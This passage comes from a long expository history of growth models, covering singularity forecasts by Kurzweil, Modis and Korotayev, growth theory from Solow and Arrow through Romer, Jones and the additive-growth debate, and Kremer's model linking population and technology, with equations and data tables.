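Critics replied that exponential growth runs out. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the singularity story simple and wrong, and objected to following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Kurzweil had already accepted that each method of computing reaches a limit. He counted five methods so far (mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, when a sixth would take over.

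This is Hart's string of S-curves applied to computing. Progress need not stop when one technology does, because another can replace it, but five successful replacements do not guarantee a sixth.

Kurzweil's data on computers were at least measurements of one quantity. He also extended the law back to the origin of life, using lists of turning points such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of writing. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected one of these lists from several sources, and it produced a three-way disagreement:

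- Modis fitted a logistic curve and concluded that the rate of change was near its peak.
- Kurzweil replotted Modis's milestones and read them as exponential acceleration.
- Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that they fit a hyperbola almost perfectly, with a singularity in 2029, but expected progress to slow around that date.

Modis answered Kurzweil in 2006. Sandberg reports that Modis criticised Kurzweil's methods, the claim that the sources were independent, and the general assumption of accelerating growth.

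Korotayev is right that a hyperbola fits the list better than an exponential, but the pattern may come from how the events were chosen. In his equation, the gap between one milestone and the next is about half the time left until 2029. Anyone who picks events that are each about half as long ago as the one before will get this pattern, and the better records of recent events encourage such a choice, as with Meyer's surges. Korotayev also fitted a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled separately, and got 2027, but Panov could have had the same bias.

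Sandberg makes a similar criticism of such lists in general, and adds that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit curves that contain one. The example with the least evidence in his survey is the astronomer Gerald Hawkins's equation for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thought, which is based on five dates. Each interval is a quarter as long as the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. Robert Aunger, who studied changes in how systems control energy, also found shrinking gaps, but he thought they had levelled off over the past century, which would rule out a singularity.

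### What the models assume

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction. People who used the same word could therefore be making quite different assumptions:

| Author | What speeds up research | What comes from outside the loop | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Cleverer machines | Not stated | Not stated |
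| Solomonoff (1985) | More machine researchers | A constant budget | Hyperbolic |
| Moravec (1999) | Faster computers | A steady human contribution | Hyperbolic |
| Kurzweil (2001) | More knowledge and computing resources | Exponential growth in those resources | Double exponential |

Solomonoff and Moravec modelled a growing quantity of research, whereas Good's argument was about quality, with each machine designing a cleverer one. Sandberg found a "notable lack" of models of how machines could do this, and Ord was still describing the same gap in 2026.

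Machines could also overtake people without any feedback. In one model Sandberg describes, human intelligence is constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. People barely notice differences between machines well below their own level, so the machines seem to make no progress and then suddenly pull ahead. The arrival of superhuman machines would not by itself show that progress had accelerated.

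Sandberg's most general finding is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He noticed that economists often choose equations that prevent this. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for example, required knowledge to stay finite at every date, and Kurzweil did much the same when he chose the double exponential.

### Who had read the earlier models

Few of these futurists built on the economists and historians who came before them. In 1959 and 1962, Good mostly cited work on brains, computers and statistics. Solomonoff listed four works, all on AI. One of their authors, Herbert Simon, had won the Nobel prize in economics, but his paper was about programs that rediscover scientific laws. In his notes, Moravec mentions only Vinge's singularity. When Kurzweil traced the history of the idea, he credited von Neumann, Good and Vinge.

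An author who didn't cite the doomsday paper may still have known about it, since it was famous. The evidence of independent discovery is strongest for Moravec, who wrote in 2003 that he had been surprised when an exponent of 2 produced a singularity. His general solution is von Foerster's 1960 formula with different letters. These rediscoveries add little evidence that real-world growth is hyperbolic, because anyone who makes the growth rate proportional to size will derive the same curve.

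Sandberg's survey brings separate traditions together, discussing Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil alongside von Foerster, Taagepera and the economists Michael Kremer and Robin Hanson. It shows that several of them had been solving nearly the same equation.

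## How growth theory brought invention inside the economy (1956 to 2026)

The futurists took it for granted that better technology would speed up further invention, but economists were slower to put that loop into their equations. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, technology improves at a given rate that people in the model cannot change. Later economists added invention to the model, first as a by-product of production and then as paid work. They could then work out what would make growth explode, hold steady or fade, and compare the answer with data on researchers.

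### Solow's model

Solow wrote *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) in response to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who assumed that production needs machines and workers in fixed proportions. In their models, if saving differs slightly from the right level, unemployment grows or inflation is prolonged. Solow let firms substitute machines for workers, which removed the instability.

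He assumed constant returns to scale but diminishing returns to capital alone. In one of his examples, output is $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\alpha$ is a fraction. With $\alpha = 1/3$, doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by only 26%. If people save a share $s$ of their income and the workforce grows at a rate $n$, capital per worker, $k$, changes by

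$$\frac{dk}{dt} = s\,k^{\alpha} - n\,k$$

The first term is new investment, and the second is the capital needed to equip new workers. As $k$ rises, the second term catches up with the first, and both $k$ and output per worker stop growing. In the long run, doubling the saving rate raises output per worker by 41%, but the growth rate returns to its earlier level. This was Solow's answer to the belief that more investment would permanently speed up growth.

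Lasting growth in output per worker had to come from technology, which Solow represented by a multiplier $A$ on output. If $A$ grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5%, because higher output leads to more saving and therefore more machines. (Solow's article gives a lower rate because of an algebra error.) This feedback loop is weak, since each extra 1% of output eventually adds 1% to capital, which adds only a third of 1% to output. Like the loop in Dixon and Thirlwall's model when its strength is below one, it amplifies growth that starts elsewhere.

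Solow also found an exception. If machines can produce something without workers, and people save enough of it, capital and output per worker can grow forever without new technology. Suppose machines alone produce a fifth of their own value each year and people save a quarter of all output. Capital then grows by at least 5% a year, and if the workforce grows by only 2%, capital per worker grows without limit.

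In 1957 Solow estimated how much technology had contributed to American growth. He took the growth of output per hour, subtracted the part that extra capital could explain, and attributed the rest to technical change. Output per hour had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed seven-eighths of the increase to technical change.

Economists call this remainder total factor productivity, or TFP. It includes anything that raises output without more capital or labour, such as better management, as well as errors in the data. Solow used "technical change" as a "short-hand expression" for any shift in the relation between inputs and output. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance", as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts. The theory therefore did not explain the most important cause of growth.

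### Learning by building aircraft

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright had reported that the labour needed to build the $N$th airframe of a given type was proportional to $N^{-1/3}$. Each doubling of total production cuts the labour by about 20%, so if the first airframe takes 100,000 hours, the eighth takes 50,000 and the 64th takes 25,000. Wright found that the cost of raw materials fell by only about 5% with each doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019).

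Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on this pattern. He complained that "trend projections are basically a confession of ignorance", as quoted by Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted in 1971), he argued that people learn by solving the problems that come up in production. He cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by almost 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

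Arrow thought that repeating the same task soon stops teaching anything, so he measured experience by all the capital goods the economy had ever built. In his model, each new machine needs less labour to run than the last, in line with Wright's curve. What a firm learns by investing also helps everyone who later builds a machine. Because firms invest for profit and are not paid for that benefit, they invest too little.

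If $m$ is the learning exponent and the workforce grows at a rate $n$, output in Arrow's model settles at a growth rate of

$$\frac{n}{1 - m}$$

With Wright's exponent of one-third and a workforce growing by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year and output per worker by 0.5%. If the workforce stops growing, growth in output per worker slows toward zero, because each doubling of total experience takes longer than the last. A factory that builds 100 aircraft a year doubles its experience in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

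It is hard to tell from cost data how much of a fall in cost comes from learning. If total production to date grows exponentially and costs fall exponentially, plotting one against the other gives Wright's curve even when neither causes the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that total production usually does follow a fairly smooth exponential, so forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on time are much the same. Suppose a product's total production grows by 10% a year while discoveries elsewhere cut its cost by 5% a year. A researcher who ignores the discoveries will find a learning exponent of about 0.5, even if the workers have learned nothing. The economist William Nordhaus warned in 2014 that estimates of learning are generally too high for this reason.

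### Romer's two models

Paul Romer returned to the problem in 1986 with a model in which growth could speed up. In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, firms invest in knowledge, and some of it spreads to other firms. Each firm gets diminishing returns from its own research, but across the economy, knowledge has increasing returns in production. A bigger stock of knowledge makes further investment more worthwhile, so growth need not slow down as it does in Solow's model.

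As evidence, Romer compared productivity growth in the leading country of each period. Output per hour fell very slightly in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785. It grew by 0.5% a year in Britain between 1785 and 1820 and by 1.4% between 1820 and 1890, and then by 2.3% in the United States between 1890 and 1979. Growth at the technological frontier had accelerated, though four averages from three countries cannot show whether knowledge was the cause. Romer assumed a maximum rate at which knowledge could grow, so growth in his model could accelerate up to that limit but could not produce a singularity.

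Knowledge in the 1986 model is still partly a side effect of investment. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made invention a job that people do for pay. Researchers produce designs, and manufacturers buy the exclusive right to use them. Because designs are nonrival, a manufacturer pays for one once and can use it for any number of units. To recover the price of the design, it must charge more for each unit than the unit costs to make. Perfect competition would drive prices down to the cost of making each unit, so Romer's inventors need patents or some other source of monopoly profit.

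A patent stops other firms from making the product, but it does not stop other researchers from learning from the design. New designs in the model appear at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A$$

where $A$ is now the stock of designs, $L$ is the number of researchers (Romer used their total skill) and $\delta$ is a constant. Each researcher produces more designs when there are more existing designs to learn from. The growth rate of $A$ is $\delta L$, which stays constant if $L$ does. Since nobody pays researchers for the help they give later researchers, the economy does too little research.

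This was endogenous growth, in which people's choices determine the long-run growth rate. But the result depends on assuming that $dA/dt$ is exactly proportional to $A$. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model".

### Creative destruction

In Romer's 1990 model, new designs add to the old ones and never replace them. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, modelled the case where new designs replace old ones in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). The economist Joseph Schumpeter had popularised the phrase "creative destruction" fifty years earlier.

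In their model, firms compete to invent a better version of a product. The winner has a monopoly until another firm improves the product further and takes the market. Each innovation multiplies productivity by the same factor. Innovations arrive at random, but more often when more people do research. If each innovation raises productivity by 10% and they arrive every five years on average, productivity grows by about 1.9% a year.

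This adds a negative feedback to the loop. A firm that expects a lot of research in future expects to lose its monopoly sooner, so it has less reason to do research now. The economy can also do too much research, because a successful inventor takes all of the previous inventor's profits, even if the new version is only slightly better. In Romer's 1990 model, the economy always does too little research.

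Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built similar models and applied them to trade in *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy* (1991). In these models, when two countries open to trade, inventors can sell to more customers and learn from each other's discoveries. They also stop duplicating inventions, because a product already made in one country is no longer worth reinventing in the other. The models formalised Smith's loop between markets and productivity and included research explicitly, although foreign competition can also lead some countries to do less research.

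Such models keep growth exponential by assuming that each step is proportional to current quality. Philippon (2022) points out in *Additive Growth* that growth becomes linear if every step is the same size.

### The idea equation

Charles Jones replaced Romer's assumption with a more general one in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers increases the number of new ideas per year. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, as Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions suggests they often do. With $\lambda = 0.75$, doubling the number of researchers produces only 68% more new ideas.

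The exponent $\varphi$ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, negative if the easiest discoveries come first, and zero if these effects cancel out.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi - 1}$$

When the number of researchers is constant, this is the general rule from the beginning of this history, with $B = \varphi - 1$. The table assumes a constant number of researchers and starts with $A = 1$ and an initial growth rate of 2% a year.

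| Year | $\varphi = 0$ | $\varphi = 0.5$ | $\varphi = 1$ | $\varphi = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 200 | 5 | 9 | 54.6 | no value |

When $\varphi$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and ends in a singularity. When it is exactly 1, growth is exponential as long as the number of researchers stays constant. (In Romer's equation, $\lambda$ is also 1.) Economists call a $\varphi$ of 1 a knife-edge, because any other value eventually gives a different kind of growth. But the difference can take a long time to appear. In this example, the singularity is 5,000 years away with $\varphi = 1.01$, and the growth rate takes 5,000 years to halve with $\varphi = 0.99$, so a century of data could not distinguish either value from 1.

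When $\varphi$ is below 1, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. This happens even at $\varphi = 0.5$, where old ideas help researchers find new ones. Each doubling of $A$ then raises each researcher's output of new ideas by 41%, but with a fixed number of researchers, that output would have to double to keep the growth rate constant.

Now let the number of researchers grow at a rate $n$. Steady growth requires $L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi-1}$ to stay constant, so the growth of $L^{\lambda}$ must exactly offset the fall in $A^{\varphi-1}$. If $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, this means $\lambda n = (1 - \varphi)g$, or

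$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1 - \varphi}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\varphi = 0.5$ and researchers growing by 1% a year, $A$ grows by 2% a year. Jones called this semi-endogenous growth. People in the model still choose to do research, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately on population growth. A subsidy that doubles the share of people doing research eventually makes $A$ four times what it would otherwise have been, but growth returns to 2% a year. Arrow's formula has the same structure.

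A value of $\varphi$ below 1 rules out an explosion only if $n$ comes from outside the model. If better technology also increases the number of researchers, the two effects combine and growth can still be hyperbolic. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, technology does this by raising population, and in later work on AI, it does so by letting machines do the research.

### Five times the researchers

Jones's evidence against $\varphi = 1$ came from data on research employment and productivity growth. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. In Romer's equation, five times as many researchers means five times the growth rate, so growth of 2% a year should have risen to 10%. American productivity growth did not rise over the period, and by some measures it fell. The pattern was similar in other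 rich countries.

The same data fit a semi-endogenous model, in which growth can hold steady because the number of researchers is increasing. But researchers cannot become a larger share of the workforce forever. In 2002 Jones calculated that about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 came from rising education and a rising share of people doing research. In his model, once both stop rising, growth slows to a rate set by population growth.

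Several economists tried to explain constant growth without this dependence on population. In their models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers among them. If the number of researchers per product stays the same, so does the growth rate, even as the total number of researchers rises. Economists couldn't test this explanation with totals for the whole economy, so they had to look at individual products.

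### More combinations than anyone can try

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman asked where the idea equation might come from. Like Ogburn, he treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, and he compared inventors to plant breeders who cross existing varieties. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950.

Suppose one pair of ideas in every hundred yields a useful new idea, and inventors try each pair once. Starting with 100 ideas, the first round produces about 50 more. Those 150 ideas form 6,225 pairs that nobody has tried, which produce 62 more, for a total of 212. The next four rounds raise the total to 324, 624, 2,044 and about 21,000. The growth rate falls a little in the second round and then rises in every round after that.

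In Weitzman's model, growth is limited by the time and money it takes to try each combination. If inventors can test only 10,000 pairs a round, they reach their capacity in the third round, when there are 11,191 untried pairs. From then on they add 100 ideas a round, however many combinations remain untried. In Weitzman's model, capacity depends on how much of its output the economy spends on developing ideas, and growth settles at a constant rate that depends on that spending. He concluded that the final limit on growth may be people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones rather than a shortage of possibilities.

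Without the processing limit, the number of combinations would produce far faster growth than anyone has seen. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, study a version in which ideas can combine in groups of any size. If every combination is equally likely to succeed, the yearly increase in the number of ideas $M$ is roughly proportional to $2^M$. This leads to a singularity if time is continuous. If ideas appear in separate rounds, growth is still explosive but the number of ideas stays finite, for the same reason as in Ord's argument about generation times. In their data, the number of American patents grew very fast until about 1860 and roughly exponentially afterwards. That is consistent with a limit on processing, though patent counts also depend on the law and on how much inventors want patents.

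### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in individual industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined it as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

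Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s. By 2014, keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year. Because this decline occurred within a single product line, it counts against the theory that growth stays constant because researchers spread out over more products. The four economists also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

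For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth from slowing.

The yearly declines are similar, but $\varphi$ differs greatly because chips improved much faster than the economy. Assuming $\lambda = 1$, the chip figures give $\varphi$ of about 0.8, so doubling the number of transistors makes the next 1% improvement only about 15% harder. For the whole economy, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports the 2020 study's central estimate of $1 - \varphi$ as 3.1, which puts $\varphi$ at −2.1, so doubling productivity makes the next 1% improvement almost nine times as hard. Dividing the growth rates gives a similar answer. Between 1948 and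 2014, American TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so each 1% of extra research went with about 0.27% more productivity.

None of these estimates puts $\varphi$ above 1, but they depend on how economists measure ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead and found that American firms are getting more of them per unit of R&D. Firms whose patenting grows faster still tend to have faster productivity growth, a link that has stayed fairly steady for four decades. But firms with the same growth in patents now grow more slowly on average, so the slowdown may come from whatever else makes firms grow. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can divide one invention among several patents, but so is TFP, which can fall for reasons unrelated to research.

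### Is growth additive?

Most studies of research productivity take a constant percentage growth rate as the standard, so anything slower counts as a decline. Some economists think this standard is wrong. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) argues that growth in rich countries since the Second World War has been closer to a straight line, and cites a 2006 study that found linear growth in 15 of 20 countries. Thomas Philippon made the same argument about total factor productivity (TFP) in 2022.

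He and two co-authors tested it more formally in February 2026. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared two models of American TFP from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. In the exponential model, productivity rises each year by a percentage that changes only slowly. In the additive model, it rises by an amount that changes only slowly:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + b_t + \text{noise}$$

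For each year, they estimated both trends from the data up to that year and forecast productivity ten years ahead. They scored each model by the probability its forecast had given to the actual value. They gave the additive model an initial weight of 10% and updated it with each new score, counting the evidence at a quarter of its usual strength to avoid overconfidence.

The additive model's weight stayed near 10% until the 1970s, then rose to almost 100%, with a short dip in the 2000s. The model's average forecast error was about a third smaller. The result held under several changes in method, including allowing for sudden breaks in the trend and using only the data available at the time.

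If TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% by the time TFP had doubled 40 years later. On this view, economists should have expected the slowdown in productivity growth that has puzzled them for decades. Output per worker still grows by increasing amounts, because higher productivity leads to more investment in machines, but its percentage growth also falls.

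Callum Jones and colleagues found the same pattern abroad. In 23 countries since 1950, the additive model's forecast error was usually a little over half the exponential model's, and it was larger in only one country. (The paper's text names Ireland as the exception, but its table of errors shows Greece.) TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic "miracles". The results for China were unclear because its growth changed sharply around 1980. Professional forecasters' predictions also fitted the additive model better, except for some optimistic White House forecasts from 2017 to 2021.

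The evidence against a steady exponential is strong, but many other curves lie between it and a straight line, and Callum Jones and colleagues say they cannot reject models with a weaker upward curve. In a July version, they limit their main claim to the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive". Few responses have been published. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* discusses Philippon's 2022 paper rather than the newer test.

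The straight line, however, depends on how technology is measured. Economists can describe technology as multiplying all output, as in this study, or as multiplying the work of each employee. If capital's share of income is a third, the second measure equals the first raised to the power 1.5, so when the first rises in a straight line, the second curves upwards. Exponential growth would be exponential on both measures. The finding therefore describes TFP well, but it doesn't establish that ideas add to one another instead of multiplying.

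The study also suggests that $\varphi$ is close to zero. This follows if effective research effort has been constant, because the idea equation with $\varphi = 0$ then gives the same increase in $A$ every year. But measured research effort has grown by about 5% a year. With $\lambda = 1$, constant increases in $A$ from 1948 to 2014 would need $\varphi$ to be about −3.7, even lower than the 2020 study's estimate. Callum Jones and colleagues reply that official R&D figures cover only part of innovation, but accept that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

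Philippon also found that the linear trend since 1650 broke in 1830 and 1930, with larger yearly increases after each break. With American TFP in 1890 set at 1, the yearly increase rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model predicted that change, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were too low.

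## More people, more ideas: models of the whole of human history (1960 to 2005)

In Charles Jones's semi-endogenous model, growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which in the long run requires population growth. The model takes that population growth as given. But for most of history population depended on technology, because better tools and crops fed more people. Several economists combined the effect of population on technology with the effect of technology on population, and used this feedback loop to model the whole of human history, including the thousands of years in which living standards hardly changed.

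### More inventors or more pressure

In 1960 most economists who wrote about population growth stressed its drawbacks, such as the strain on land and savings. Kuznets (1960) set out the benefits in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*. He supposed that 0.05% of people are born geniuses and that larger shares are talented or clearly more able than average. If a country grows from 10 million people to 20 million and educates them as well as before, its number of geniuses rises from 5,000 to 10,000.

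Kuznets expected each member of the larger group to produce more as well. Discoveries in chemistry help physicists, so a group large enough to cover many related fields gets more out of each discovery. Creative people also benefit from contact with each other, which he thought was why intellectual progress had mostly happened in large cities. His argument implies that $\lambda$ in the idea equation is above 1, whereas the long list of duplicated inventions suggests that it is below 1.

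He called his argument "clearly venturesome". It assumes that each generation gets as much schooling and equipment as the last, which poor countries may be unable to afford. He found little support for it in statistics since the late 18th century. He knew of no country where output per person had fallen over the long run while population kept growing, but differences in population growth did not seem to explain why some countries got richer faster than others.

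The American economist Julian Simon made the idea famous in his book *The Ultimate Resource*. In the chapter *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, he traced it back to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that an "ingenious curious man" is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Simon argued that progress was extremely slow 10,000 years ago, when there were very few people, even though important improvements should have been easier to find because so much was still undiscovered.

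China and India are the usual counterexamples, since they had huge populations but did not industrialise first. Simon replied that poverty limited how many people the two countries could educate in his own time, and that despotic government had held back invention in China in earlier centuries, as David Hume had argued in the 18th century. He may be right, but his reply makes the theory hard to test by comparing countries, because its defenders can blame bad institutions whenever a populous country invents little.

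In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that farming communities change from within, as population growth makes life harder and leads them to new methods. Where land is plentiful, farmers may crop a plot for a year or two and then leave it for at least 20 years. As their numbers grow, they have to return to it sooner and do more work to keep it fertile. The geographers Curry and Koczberski summarise this as farmers substituting labour for land and becoming less efficient. Farmers get more food from each acre but less from each hour of work, so they have no reason to change until crowding forces them to.

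The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), objected to the idea that need drives innovation. If it did, he argued, people would innovate less as they got richer, but income and the pace of innovation have risen together. His objection is stronger against a general theory of invention than against Boserup's account of farming villages, where people were rarely rich enough to stop worrying about food.

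### Joining the two links

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population grows whenever people have more than they need to live on, until the extra people have used up the gain. In 1988 the American economist Ronald Lee combined this with Boserup's claim that crowding leads to better technology. In his model, population and technology each raise the other, so both accelerate.

Roodman points out that the growth rates in Lee's model depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so the model's solution is a double exponential and never reaches a singularity.

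Lee also found that the loop would be hard to see in historical records. Extra people first make everyone poorer, perhaps for several centuries, because there is less land per person, and better technology raises incomes only later. Even if population rose and fell over 500 years, income would mostly move in the opposite direction, so a historian might conclude that population growth simply causes poverty.

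Kremer simplified Lee's model and made technology respond to population itself instead of its logarithm. He began with an economy that produces output $Y$ from technology $A$, population $p$ and a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output. Income per person is $Y/p = A\,p^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as population rises.

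The Malthusian step holds income per person at a subsistence level, $\bar{y}$. Setting $A\,p^{\alpha-1} = \bar{y}$ gives the population that technology can support:

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. Kremer suggested that $\alpha$ might be about two-thirds, which makes the exponent 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

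Kremer took the other link from Kuznets and Simon. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage, technology grows at a rate $gp$, where $g$ measures inventiveness per person. Combining the two links gives

$$\text{growth rate of } p = \frac{g\,p}{1-\alpha}$$

This is the doomsday equation with $k = 1$, now derived from assumptions about farming and invention. The model applies to the whole world, or to any region cut off from the rest. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but, as Kremer pointed out, Belgians could use technology invented all over the world.

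### Acceleration when ideas get harder to find

Jones had already circulated his criticism of the assumption that each invention adds a constant percentage. Kremer therefore also tried the idea equation, with $\lambda$ for the effect of more researchers and $\varphi$ for the effect of existing knowledge. The growth rate of population is then proportional to $p^B$, where

$$B = \lambda - (1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)$$

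If $\lambda = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so a constant number of researchers would make technology rise in a straight line. But when $\alpha$ is two-thirds, $B$ is also two-thirds, and population growth is hyperbolic because better technology keeps increasing the number of researchers. This increase more than offsets the decline in the percentage that each invention adds.

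With these values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, $B$ is positive whenever $\varphi$ is above −2. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration. The 2020 estimate for the whole American economy, −2.1, is just below this boundary, though it comes from a period when population no longer followed technology.

Kremer fitted this version to world population and estimated $B$ at between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the data and whether he stopped in 1960. If $B$ is about 1, $\varphi$ is no more than 1 and land still limits population, then $\lambda$ has to be about 1 or higher. He also calculated that $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\varphi = 0.4$ would fit both the historical acceleration and modern growth, if technology now improves steadily by 2% a year while population grows by 1%. These values agree with Kuznets, but the calculation fails if modern growth is only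 temporarily that fast, as Jones later argued it is.

### A million years of population

Kremer assembled population estimates from a million years ago to 1990, which gave him 37 periods, and tested whether population grew faster in periods that began with more people. Each extra billion people went with annual growth about half a percentage point higher (coefficient 0.524, standard error 0.026). Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates ($R^2 = 0.92$). The constant was close to zero, as the model requires.

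The table compares the growth that his regression implies with the growth in his data for some of the periods:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth from the regression | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
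| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The high $R^2$ reflects recent history more than the distant past, because about three-quarters of the variation in growth rates comes from the eight periods that began in 1900 or later. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, but $R^2$ fell to 0.62. Population also grew faster between 1000 BC and 200 BC than in any of his periods over the next 1,200 years, although the population was larger by then.

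Kremer replied that the trend was clear over longer spans. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The pattern also held in three other sets of population estimates, although all such figures for ancient times are rough. Roodman objects that Kremer's method treats the random shocks in each period as independent. In a feedback loop, a plague slows later growth because it leaves fewer inventors. The small standard error therefore probably makes the estimate of the feedback look more precise than it is.

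Population growth could have accelerated even if extra people did not speed up invention, because each invention could have made the next ones easier. Kremer calculated that this would require $\varphi$ of about 4, which means that doubling the level of technology makes its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War and its growth rate had not risen, so he rejected this explanation for modern times. It could still be true of earlier times if $\varphi$ has since fallen, but he thought such a fall implausible because science has made invention more systematic.

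### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting polar ice raised the sea and flooded land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

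By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower used on the mainland. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance that the four regions still inhabited would rank in the same order by technology as by land area would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it would be 1 in 120.

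Kremer also calculated the population density that his model implied for each region. He assumed equally good land everywhere and a starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the strength of the loop to match the Old World exactly:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in the model, 1500 | Estimated people per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
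| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.018–0.074 |

The model correctly predicts that population density hardly rose in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. To match the Old World, Kremer had to assume that each extra billion people adds 3.35 percentage points to annual growth, over six times the figure from his regression. Feedback that strong would have made the Old World's population infinite in about 1573. He admitted that the exercise rested on "heroic assumptions" and suggested several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality.

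The ranking is better evidence than these densities, but it rests on only five regions, and the odds of 1 in 120 assume that nothing else about a large region would help its technology. A larger region is likely to have more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking regardless of how many inventors it had. Tasmanians had even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. This suggests that a small population can forget techniques as well as invent fewer, and Kremer's basic equation leaves out forgetting.

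### More people but no richer

Kremer's model also assumes that, before modern times, better technology increased the population but not income per person. He did not test this assumption, but Ashraf and Galor (2011) did in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

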